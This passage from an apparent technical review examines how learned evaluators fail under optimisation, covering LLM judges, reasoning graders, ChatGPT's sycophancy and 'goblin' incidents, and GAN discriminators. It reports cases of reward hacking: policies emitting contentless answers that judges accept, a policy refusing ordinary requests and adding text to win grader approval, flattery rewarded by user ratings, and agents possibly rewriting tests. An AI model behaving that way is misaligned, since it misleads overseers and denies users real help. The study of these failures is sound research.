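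With 6-billion-parameter models for both writing and checking, the method slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose up to 400 samples (about 5 nats by the best-of-n formula), then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the checker rates highly. They reported the decline a year before Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the same pattern.

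Cobbe and colleagues found that a large model writing solutions and a small model checking them did much better than a small writer with a large checker. They took this as a sign that checkers may often rely on coarse cues instead of following the reasoning. A large enough sample of solutions is likely to include a bad one that has those cues.

Taking a vote on the final answer among several top-ranked solutions improved the results. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 sampled solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200. A wrong solution that the checker scores highly then wins only if other high-scoring solutions reach the same answer. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, as numbers do, so it would not transfer easily to summaries or advice.

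A language model checker can accept responses that contain no solution even when it has a reference answer, which should make checking much easier because the checker only has to compare. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of formulaic opening text with no solution. The checker, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently marked them correct.

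They then gave ten empty or formulaic responses to a range of graders. On a broad set of factual and commonsense questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1 accepted fewer than 1%, although o1 accepted one of the responses about 11% of the time on a different set of questions. Graders meant to assess real attempts at a solution may be unreliable when a response contains none.

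To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 labelled examples from an existing checker's training set and added 20,000 responses containing only the first sentence of a longer solution, all labelled incorrect. A 7-billion-parameter checker trained on the original examples had accepted some contentless responses more than 10% of the time. Checkers with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on the larger set accepted such responses about 5% of the time or less, and often accepted none. The smaller checker still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers.

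The repair adds examples of the kind that the checker misjudged, as relabelling a policy's outputs does. The ten test responses did not appear in the new training data, so the checker had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. But the test responses and the new training examples were both mostly the openings of solutions, and success on ten fixed responses doesn't rule out that a policy could find another kind of empty answer that the checker accepts.

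Removing the question from the checker's instructions also reduced the errors substantially. This may be because a grader given the question can work out the answer itself and then credit the response with it, much as rubric graders give credit for claims that do not appear in an answer.

### Graders that reason before scoring

A grader can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The hope is that this will make it rely less on surface cues and so generalise better to unfamiliar answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies from 2025 found reasoning graders more accurate on fixed benchmarks such as RewardBench. But Zhao and colleagues found that asking an answer checker to reason step by step did not reliably stop it from accepting empty answers and sometimes made the problem worse.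 The same was true of taking a majority vote over several verdicts.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested reasoning graders in actual training, using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold grader, which rated answers from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its ratings. Some of these models output only a rating. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of those had been trained to imitate the gold grader's reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

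The table lists four of the graders. Agreement with the gold grader is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Grader | Agreement on held-out answers | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold grader | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning imitated from the gold grader | 89.3 | High, but earned by misleading answers |
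| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |

Most policies trained with graders that did not reason reached the maximum proxy score while their gold scores fell. Larger graders raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but no grader size prevented the decline, and neither did a KL penalty. Agreement with the gold grader on held-out data was a poor guide to these results. The grader with rubrics agreed more closely than the reasoning grader did, yet policies still exploited it.

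Policies trained against reasoning graders learned to mislead the gold grader. Their gold scores kept rising, steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps, which looked like success until the researchers read the answers. In the 100 outputs they inspected, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led graders to approve the refusals. Rewriting the gold grader's instructions several times did not stop it. The same policy won about 90% of comparisons against a baseline model in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

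Graders trained on the gold grader's reasoning probably copied its weaknesses along with its strengths, so answers that fooled one also fooled the other. When reasoning graders were trained without the gold grader's reasoning, policies exploited them in the usual way and the policies' gold scores stayed low. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reasoning helps a grader reproduce another grader's judgment, but not that it makes the judgment hold up when a policy is optimised against it.

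It also weakens the premise, common to much of the research on overoptimisation, that a larger model's score can be treated as the true objective. Yang and colleagues relied on such a score too, but their gold scores fell, so their policies had evidently not learned to exploit the gold grader in this way. A rising gold score is less trustworthy than a falling one, and checking it by reading a sample of the answers takes little effort.

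More reasoning by the grader helped on the measure that Liu, Yu and colleagues used. Policies hacked the reward more severely when their graders wrote about 40 tokens before rating an answer than when they wrote about 200, and policies trained with graders that wrote nearly 1,000 reached the highest gold scores on average. Running the reasoning graders took as many processors as training the policy.

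### Rules in place of a grader

Some tasks don't need a learned evaluator. A program can compare a final number with the correct one or run the policy's code against a set of tests. Fixed rules like these have no training distribution, so they can't fail because an input falls outside it. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for such tasks when it trained DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering.

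A check on the final answer can still measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues note that it does not assess how the policy reached the answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a valid solution. Cobbe and colleagues had found this problem in their labels, where some solutions reached the correct number through flawed steps. If the policy is an agent that can edit files, it may also be able to rewrite the tests meant to check its code.

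Rules can be too strict as well. The answers 1/2, 0.5 and 50% all express the same probability, but a program that compares the text exactly would accept only one of them. Programmers can allow for different ways of writing a number, but not for every way of wording an explanation. Zhao and colleagues describe language-model checkers as a replacement for such inflexible rules, so extending this kind of training to free-form answers means relying on a learned evaluator again. The kind of medical advice that HealthBench tests often has no single reference answer, and a simple rule could check only a few details, such as whether a particular phrase appears.

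## Two ChatGPT training failures: flattery and goblins

Most replies in everyday conversation can't be checked against a correct answer, so OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a mixture of reward signals, some of which reflect what users like. This training twice produced an unintended habit that reached the public. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot flatter its users, and from November 2025 successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI published accounts of both incidents but did not include gold scores from different stages of training, so the causes are harder to establish than in the experiments.

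### Several signals, one reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Engineers followed the usual sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but used several reward signals, which covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked the answer. The relative weights of these signals affected the result.

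The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users never see the responses a model samples during training, so a learned evaluator presumably predicted their ratings, though OpenAI doesn't describe one. OpenAI thinks the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user may be rewarding a correct answer or a compliment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

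OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined the scores or what the primary signal was.

An invented example shows how separate tests could miss such an effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.25 points in favour of flattery. The reference policy flatters in 10% of its answers, and the KL penalty has a strength of τ = 0.1. Under the exact solution of the penalised objective, the trained policy flatters in 0.3% of its answers with any one change, 4% with two and 33% with all three. Each change looks harmless when tested alone because the frank answer still scores higher.

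### The checks and the rollback

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The results of its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, were generally good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it.

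Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with employees, that the version that won the A/B test was known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI released it anyway, because the measurements were favourable.

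The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

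Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The changes made in April therefore can't explain all of the flattery.

### Did the evaluator misjudge flattery?

An evaluator fails on unfamiliar outputs if it predicts that people will like them and people do not. The A/B test is some evidence against such a failure, because participants rated the new model's own answers and the results favoured the update. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, which should have exposed the error if the thumbs signal had badly overrated flattery.

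More likely, the signal predicted users' ratings fairly well, but the ratings were a poor measure of a good answer. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is causal Goodhart, since a compliment can earn a thumbs-up without improving the answer. New ratings from the same users would not have fixed the problem.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, blames the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

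Some users valued an agreeable chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, and some of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how a preference of this kind passes into a policy. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Under the exact solution of the penalised objective, agreement becomes more common if and only if

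average of e^(r/τ) over agreeing answers > average of e^(r/τ) over correcting answers

with both averages taken under the reference policy. When the KL penalty is strong, this reduces to comparing the two average rewards. When it is weak, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can decide the outcome, even if correcting answers score higher on average.

They then added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and measured the difference. For each question, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. An ordinary reward model can therefore encourage sycophancy even without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

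Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to the preference data rather than to a failure of reward modelling. However, their theory assumes unlimited comparisons, so it leaves out the errors that a real reward model makes on unfamiliar answers. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a false belief will favour the answer that confirms it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users rating answers to their own prompts, but the conjecture has not been tested.

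The complaints after the release suggest that the other explanation, extremal Goodhart, is still possible. If users had rated mostly mild flattery in the past, the evaluator could have learned to reward flattery and kept raising the score even at levels users found absurd. A small A/B test might not reveal this if most participants were mildly pleased and a few were repelled. However, the loudest complaints are a poor guide to average opinion, so they do not refute the test.

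Comparing predicted with actual thumbs ratings at several points in training would show which explanation is right. If both rose, OpenAI chose a bad signal or gave it too much weight. If the predicted ratings rose while the actual ratings fell, the evaluator was failing on new outputs. OpenAI published neither set of ratings, nor the weights it gave the reward signals. It also did not publish the result of repeating the training without the thumbs signal, which would show how much of the flattery that signal caused.

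### Penalising flattery

If the preference for agreement comes from the data, engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt. This penalty is τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages above, or zero if the correcting answers already have the higher average. In the invented example, the flattering answer leads by 0.15 points, so the penalty is 0.15. It returns flattery to the reference policy's 10%, but removing flattery altogether would take a larger penalty.

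The penalty requires detecting agreement, which is often implicit. The detector would usually be another learned evaluator, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a related remedy, in which the company scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the standard model, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

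These are large reductions, but OpenAI does not say what produced the scores. If it used the same evaluator for both the training reward and the measurements, these figures would leave out any flattery the evaluator could not detect.

### A reward for nerdiness

The second incident began with an optional personality called Nerdy. Its instructions described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who would undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a separate reward signal encouraged this style during reinforcement learning. The signal applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, and it turned out to give particularly high rewards to creature metaphors.

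OpenAI first measured the habit after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in a check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects examples from users, including the explanation "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

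The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. This does not prove that the reward caused the difference, because instructions to be playful could have led to more mentions of goblins without any special training.

The training outputs provided stronger evidence. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

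That percentage is the share of datasets, not outputs, in which the reward favoured creature words, and it doesn't show how strong the preference was. A reward unaffected by the words would favour them in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If the datasets were independent, a result of at least 16 out of 21 would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

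### How the goblins spread

A reward restricted to one personality should in principle affect only that personality. To check whether it did, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Since the instructions did not change during training, they cannot explain the rise. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training, which is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of answer. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI does not report one.

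OpenAI also describes a slower route. The reward makes a creature metaphor more common in the model's outputs, engineers include some of those outputs in the fine-tuning data, and the next round of reinforcement learning starts from a model that already uses the metaphor more often. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

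Repeatedly training new models on earlier models' outputs can amplify a small bias in the reward. Suppose the reward triples the odds of a goblin metaphor in each generation, and each new reference policy copies the previous model's outputs exactly. A metaphor that starts in 1 answer in 10,000 appears in about 81 in 10,000 after four generations. Real fine-tuning data also come from other sources, so growth would normally be slower.

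A KL penalty would do little to prevent this. Even the whole increase in the example adds less than 0.03 nats of KL divergence, counting only whether an answer contains the metaphor. Once the reference policy has the habit, the penalty also makes the habit harder to train out.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's reasoning version mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words for future training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

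This increase shows that withdrawing the personality was not enough, but it does not isolate the effect of the reused outputs. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was still active while GPT-5.5 trained. Training two copies of the model, one with the creature examples and one without, would measure how much the reused outputs contributed.

As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice. The instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction. The data filter does affect what a model learns, but it only catches words that someone has already noticed. If the same reward also favoured a less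 conspicuous phrase, the filter would miss it.

### Spurious word or repeated joke?

*The Goblins Are the Paperclips* describes creature metaphors as a shortcut to the Nerdy reward. On this reading, the evaluator had learned a spurious feature. It rewarded creature words in themselves because they often accompanied playful writing, and the policy added them to get that reward. This would be another case of causal Goodhart, and it could happen without any answer looking unusual.

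OpenAI's comparison fits this reading but cannot confirm it. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the evaluator was rewarding the style it was meant to reward. Engineers could test this by replacing "goblin" with an equally playful word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but OpenAI does not report doing so. A consistent drop in score would show that the evaluator was rewarding the word itself.

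The evaluator may have scored each answer correctly. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The problem was repetition, and a reward that scores one answer at a time does not account for how often the model uses the same joke in other answers. New labels would have the same weakness if each labeller saw only a few answers. A penalty on phrases that recur across many conversations would address repetition directly, whereas a spurious preference would have to be corrected in the evaluator.

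The correction depends on what kind of evaluator produced the Nerdy scores. Mother Jones refers to rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI does not identify the source. If the scores came from a reward model trained on comparisons, those comparisons could show whether people had preferred creature metaphors from the start. If a language model graded answers against a description of the personality, its instructions would be the first place to look. The audit also does not separate early outputs from late ones. A preference already present in early outputs would be an ordinary bias that testing before training could have found, while one that appeared only later would point to failure under distribution shift.

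## Discriminators in generative adversarial networks

A discriminator gets fresh labels at almost every step of training, because the training program can label each image by its source. Discriminators still lag behind the generator, lose the ability to recognise its earlier outputs and memorise the real data, and they can be too accurate to be useful. Stale labels are therefore not the only reason that learned evaluators fail on unfamiliar outputs.

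### The training loop

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that x is real. Both networks train on one quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

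V is high when the discriminator gives real images scores near 1 and generated images scores near 0. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The program draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V.
2. It generates a new batch and adjusts the generator's weights to lower V.

In the second step, the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the discriminator's score, then uses this to calculate how to change the generator's weights. The generator therefore learns from the slope of the score as well as its value.

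Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for every generator step. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would have taken too much computation and, with a finite dataset, caused overfitting.

### The optimal discriminator

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) poses the best discriminator as an exercise, in which D(x) can take any value at each x independently of its values elsewhere. Let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the densities of real and generated images at x. The contribution of x to V is then

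p_data(x) × log D(x) + p_gen(x) × log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), and so

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

If the data density and the generator density are both zero at an image x, that image contributes nothing to the loss, whatever the value of D(x). Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. A neural network still outputs a number for such an image, but the loss does not determine that number.

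The table applies the formula to an invented generator of face photographs.

| Kind of image | Share of real images | Share of generated images | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, facing the camera | 60% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Sharp, in profile | 40% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0% | 60% | 0 |
| Three eyes | 0% | 0% | undefined |

The discriminator scores profiles higher than front views, although both are equally realistic, because the generator produces too few profiles. A discriminator's score therefore depends on the current generator, whereas a reward model is supposed to measure quality on a scale that stays fixed as the policy changes.

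Suppose the discriminator stops training. V is then an average over the generator's outputs with D fixed, so the generator lowers V most by producing only the kind of image that D scores highest. These images are profiles, unless D happens to score faces with three eyes above 0.80. Goodfellow and colleagues warn against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then map many random inputs to the same output. This loss of variety is called mode collapse.

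Retraining the discriminator corrects the error but can create a new one. If the generator has switched entirely to profiles, D* falls to 0.29 for profiles and rises to 1 for front views, which will push the generator back towards front views. Since the generator no longer produces blurred faces, D* is also undefined for them.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, both networks have enough capacity, and the generator's updates are small enough. The optimal discriminator D* then outputs 1/2 for every image that either distribution can produce. The failures below arise because real discriminators are not optimal, or because an optimal one gives the generator nothing to learn from.

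### When the discriminator is too accurate

A more accurate discriminator can be worse at training the generator, as Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a convolutional generative adversarial network for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the data), then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images were very good. As the discriminator trained, the gradient passed to the generator shrank, by as much as five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps.

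Their explanation is geometric. A generator usually has far fewer random inputs than its images have pixels, so its outputs fill only a thin sheet in the space of possible images. Real photographs probably lie on a thin sheet as well. Two such sheets almost never coincide over a sizeable region, just as two curves drawn at random on paper may cross but hardly ever share a segment. Some discriminator can therefore score 1 on practically all real images and 0 on practically all generated ones. Its slope is zero at almost every point of both sheets, so it gives the generator no information about how to improve an image.

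When the discriminator is perfect, a generator that minimises V also minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is zero for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose every real image is the number 0 and every generated image is the number θ. The divergence is log 2 at both θ = 5 and θ = 0.001, so moving θ closer to 0 does not reduce the divergence until θ is exactly 0.

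Goodfellow and colleagues noticed weak gradients early in training and proposed training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))). For a generated image with D = 0.001, this makes the gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before conversion to a probability) about 1,000 times larger. But Arjovsky and Bottou found that with this loss the gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the network had converged. The resulting updates made the images noticeably worse.

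One remedy is to add random noise to both real and generated images before the discriminator scores them. The noise spreads out the two distributions until they overlap, so the optimal discriminator has a gradient the generator can learn from. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that this gradient moves generated images towards nearby real ones and away from regions where the generator already produces too many images. Engineers can reduce the noise as training proceeds.

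The noise has to be present in the generator's update too. If noise is added only when training the discriminator, the discriminator almost never trains on the exact, noise-free images that the generator produces, so errors on them barely affect its loss. The generator would be optimised on those same images, and Arjovsky and Bottou expect it to find adversarial examples, meaningless images with high scores. Reward models fail in the same way, and here training one network with noise and the other without it is enough to cause the failure.

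Gradient penalties are another remedy. They add a term to the discriminator's loss that grows with the slope of its score. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, compare three:

- a penalty on the squared slope at real images;
- a penalty on the squared slope at random points on the line between a real and a generated image;
- a penalty at the same in-between points for any slope other than 1, used in a variant called WGAN-GP.

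The second and third act in the gap between real and generated data, where the ordinary loss does not determine the discriminator's score. If the score has to rise by a fixed amount across the gap, the average squared slope is smallest when the rise is even. Squeezing the rise into a hundredth of the distance makes that average 100 times as large. The penalty therefore spreads the rise across the gap, which gives the generator a gradient to follow.

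Thanh-Tung and Tran tested the three penalties on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, repeating each run with ten random seeds. They plotted the discriminator's score along a random line through each real image. Moving along the line only adds noise to the digit, so the score should peak at the real image. With each penalty, it did so throughout training. The generated digits were also better and more varied than without a penalty.

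### Forgetting earlier fakes

In the invented example, D* became undefined for blurred faces as soon as the generator stopped producing them. A discriminator that had learned to reject them might still do so, but the loss no longer penalises it for accepting them. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when trained only on new examples, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*, tested whether a discriminator forgets how to recognise earlier fakes. They trained a generative adversarial network on MNIST and drew 70,000 images from the generator at regular intervals, producing a series of fake MNIST datasets. They then trained a single new discriminator on these datasets in sequence, without returning to earlier ones, and measured how many images from the earlier datasets it still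 identified as fake. After it trained on each new dataset, its accuracy on the previous one dropped steeply.

This test exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the discriminator trained to convergence on each dataset, whereas in normal training the generator changes a little at every step. But Thanh-Tung and Tran saw forgetting during ordinary training too. When the real data were eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, the generator collapsed onto a small area and moved around the circle indefinitely, because the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. On MNIST without a penalty, the score along the random line fell steadily through every real image at step 100,000 and rose steadily through every one at step 200,000, so the discriminator had reversed its preference between adding and subtracting the same noise pattern.

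The severity of the problem varies with the task. A convolutional network trained on photographs of celebrities forgot less and produced recognisable faces, but the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small photographs, behaved much as it had on MNIST.

The most direct defence is to store old fakes. Liang and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Shrivastava and colleagues that replaces half the generated images in each discriminator batch with images from earlier generators. Suppose that half the fakes in the example come from the original generator and half from a current one that produces only profiles. D* is then 0.80 for front views, 0.42 for profiles and 0 for blurred faces. With only current fakes, it would be 1, 0.29 and undefined. The stored images keep blurred faces in the training data and make the scores swing less. However, they take up storage, and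 the discriminator trains on only half as many current fakes.

Liang and colleagues avoided storage with elastic weight consolidation, which protects the discriminator's weights instead of its data. At regular intervals, the method estimates how much each weight matters by squaring the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The discriminator's loss then includes the penalty

(λ/2) × sum over weights of importance × (current value − remembered value)²

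The discriminator is penalised for changing weights that mattered for recognising earlier fakes, but not for changing the others. Each weight's importance and stored value are running totals in which old contributions fade, so the discriminator isn't held close to its poor early versions, and memory use does not grow during training.

In the fake MNIST test, the discriminator still forgot, but less severely. On the eight clusters, the average quality score over ten runs rose from 2.8 to 7.7, close to the 7.9 that real data would get, and training slowed by about 16%. The table gives results for photographs, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features an image classifier computes from generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

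| Data | Network | FID without consolidation | FID with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Convolutional | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional with spectral normalisation | 27.2 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | WGAN-GP | 30.2 | 29.7 |

Consolidation helped least where the discriminator already had a gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) or spectral normalisation, both of which limit how steeply the score can change. This suggests the defences overlap. Thanh-Tung and Tran likewise argue that gradient penalties reduce forgetting, since a discriminator whose score peaks at every real image can't simply push the generator away from its current outputs.

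Liang and colleagues also tried consolidation on a network that generates image captions. Compared with the same network without consolidation, its captions shared more word sequences with human-written ones, but also more with each other. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from safer, more repetitive sentences.

### Memorising the real images

The derivation of D* assumes that p_data is known, but a discriminator is trained on only a finite sample from it. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes the ideal discriminator from the "empirical" one trained in practice. With a small dataset, the difference can be large. For example, even if a generator sampled perfectly from the distribution of real faces, a discriminator that had memorised the training photographs could score those as real and everything else as fake, penalising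 the generator for new faces that have nothing wrong with them.

For *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, a leading image generator at the time, on subsets of two large photograph collections, one of faces and one of cats. FID improved at first and then got worse, and it began to worsen sooner in runs with less data. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped early in training but moved apart as it became more confident, and FID began to worsen at about the point where they no longer overlapped enough. The discriminator's accuracy on held-out real photographs also fell, as it would if the discriminator were memorising its training images.

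This resembles the overoptimisation curves in earlier sections, but here continued updating of the evaluator is part of the cause. The discriminator can memorise more of the real photographs each time it trains on them, and an unlimited supply of new fakes cannot make up for a shortage of real examples. The problem is easy to detect by testing the discriminator on a few real photographs held back from training.

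Karras and colleagues' defence is to alter the images so that the discriminator never sees the original photographs consistently enough to memorise them. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes their method as a pipeline of 18 transformations applied at random to both real and generated images, including those used to update the generator. The probability p of each transformation is adjusted automatically using a measure of overfitting that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

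A generator can avoid learning to produce altered images, provided that the original distribution can be recovered after the transformations. Suppose the pipeline turns 20% of all images, real and generated, upside down. Real photographs, which all start upright, become 80% upright. If only half of the generator's images were upright, they would still be 50% upright after the pipeline, and the discriminator could detect the difference. Only a generator that always produces upright images matches the real ones. If the pipeline turned 50% upside down, every generator would end up at 50%, and the discriminator could no longer provide a training signal about which way up a face should be.

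According to the 2025 survey, extensive experiments showed no overfitting with this augmentation method, even on small datasets. That is a stronger result than consolidation achieved against forgetting. But augmentation can't supply information that the dataset lacks. If a few hundred photographs include no one wearing glasses, flipped and recoloured versions won't either, and the discriminator may still give a realistic face with glasses a low score.

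### Can a finished discriminator be reused?

The formula for D* gives two reasons to doubt that a trained discriminator can detect bad outputs. If training has succeeded completely, D* is 1/2 for every realistic image, so the score cannot rank them. The loss also no longer constrains the score on anything the final generator doesn't produce, including the obvious failures of earlier generators. Within 500 steps, Thanh-Tung and Tran's discriminator could no longer detect such failures.

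Engineers can prepare a discriminator for reuse by training it on deliberately flawed fakes. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) proves that adding these fakes does not change what the generator should learn, as long as none of them could be real data. If they make up half the fakes in training, the optimal discriminator at the end of a perfect run scores real images 2/3 instead of 1/2 and the added fakes 0, so it can still detect those particular faults. In the invented example, engineers could add drawings of faces with three eyes, which would change the last row of the table from undefined to 0.

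A buffer of the generator's old outputs also keeps earlier faults in the training data. The theorem doesn't cover this method, because a good generator's old outputs may be indistinguishable from real images. Labelling them as fake pushes the generator away from images it should produce, although the effect fades if the buffer is refreshed as the generator improves.

These measures protect only against faults that someone anticipated or an earlier generator produced. A new generator optimised against the frozen discriminator could produce others. The clearest test of this comes from language models.

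### Frozen and co-trained rewards for language models

Companies often sell access to a language model without revealing the probabilities it assigns to words. Anyone training a smaller model (the student) to imitate it (the teacher) has only its written answers to work with, and usually fine-tunes the student on them. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a discriminator so that the student could also learn from its own answers, and called the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

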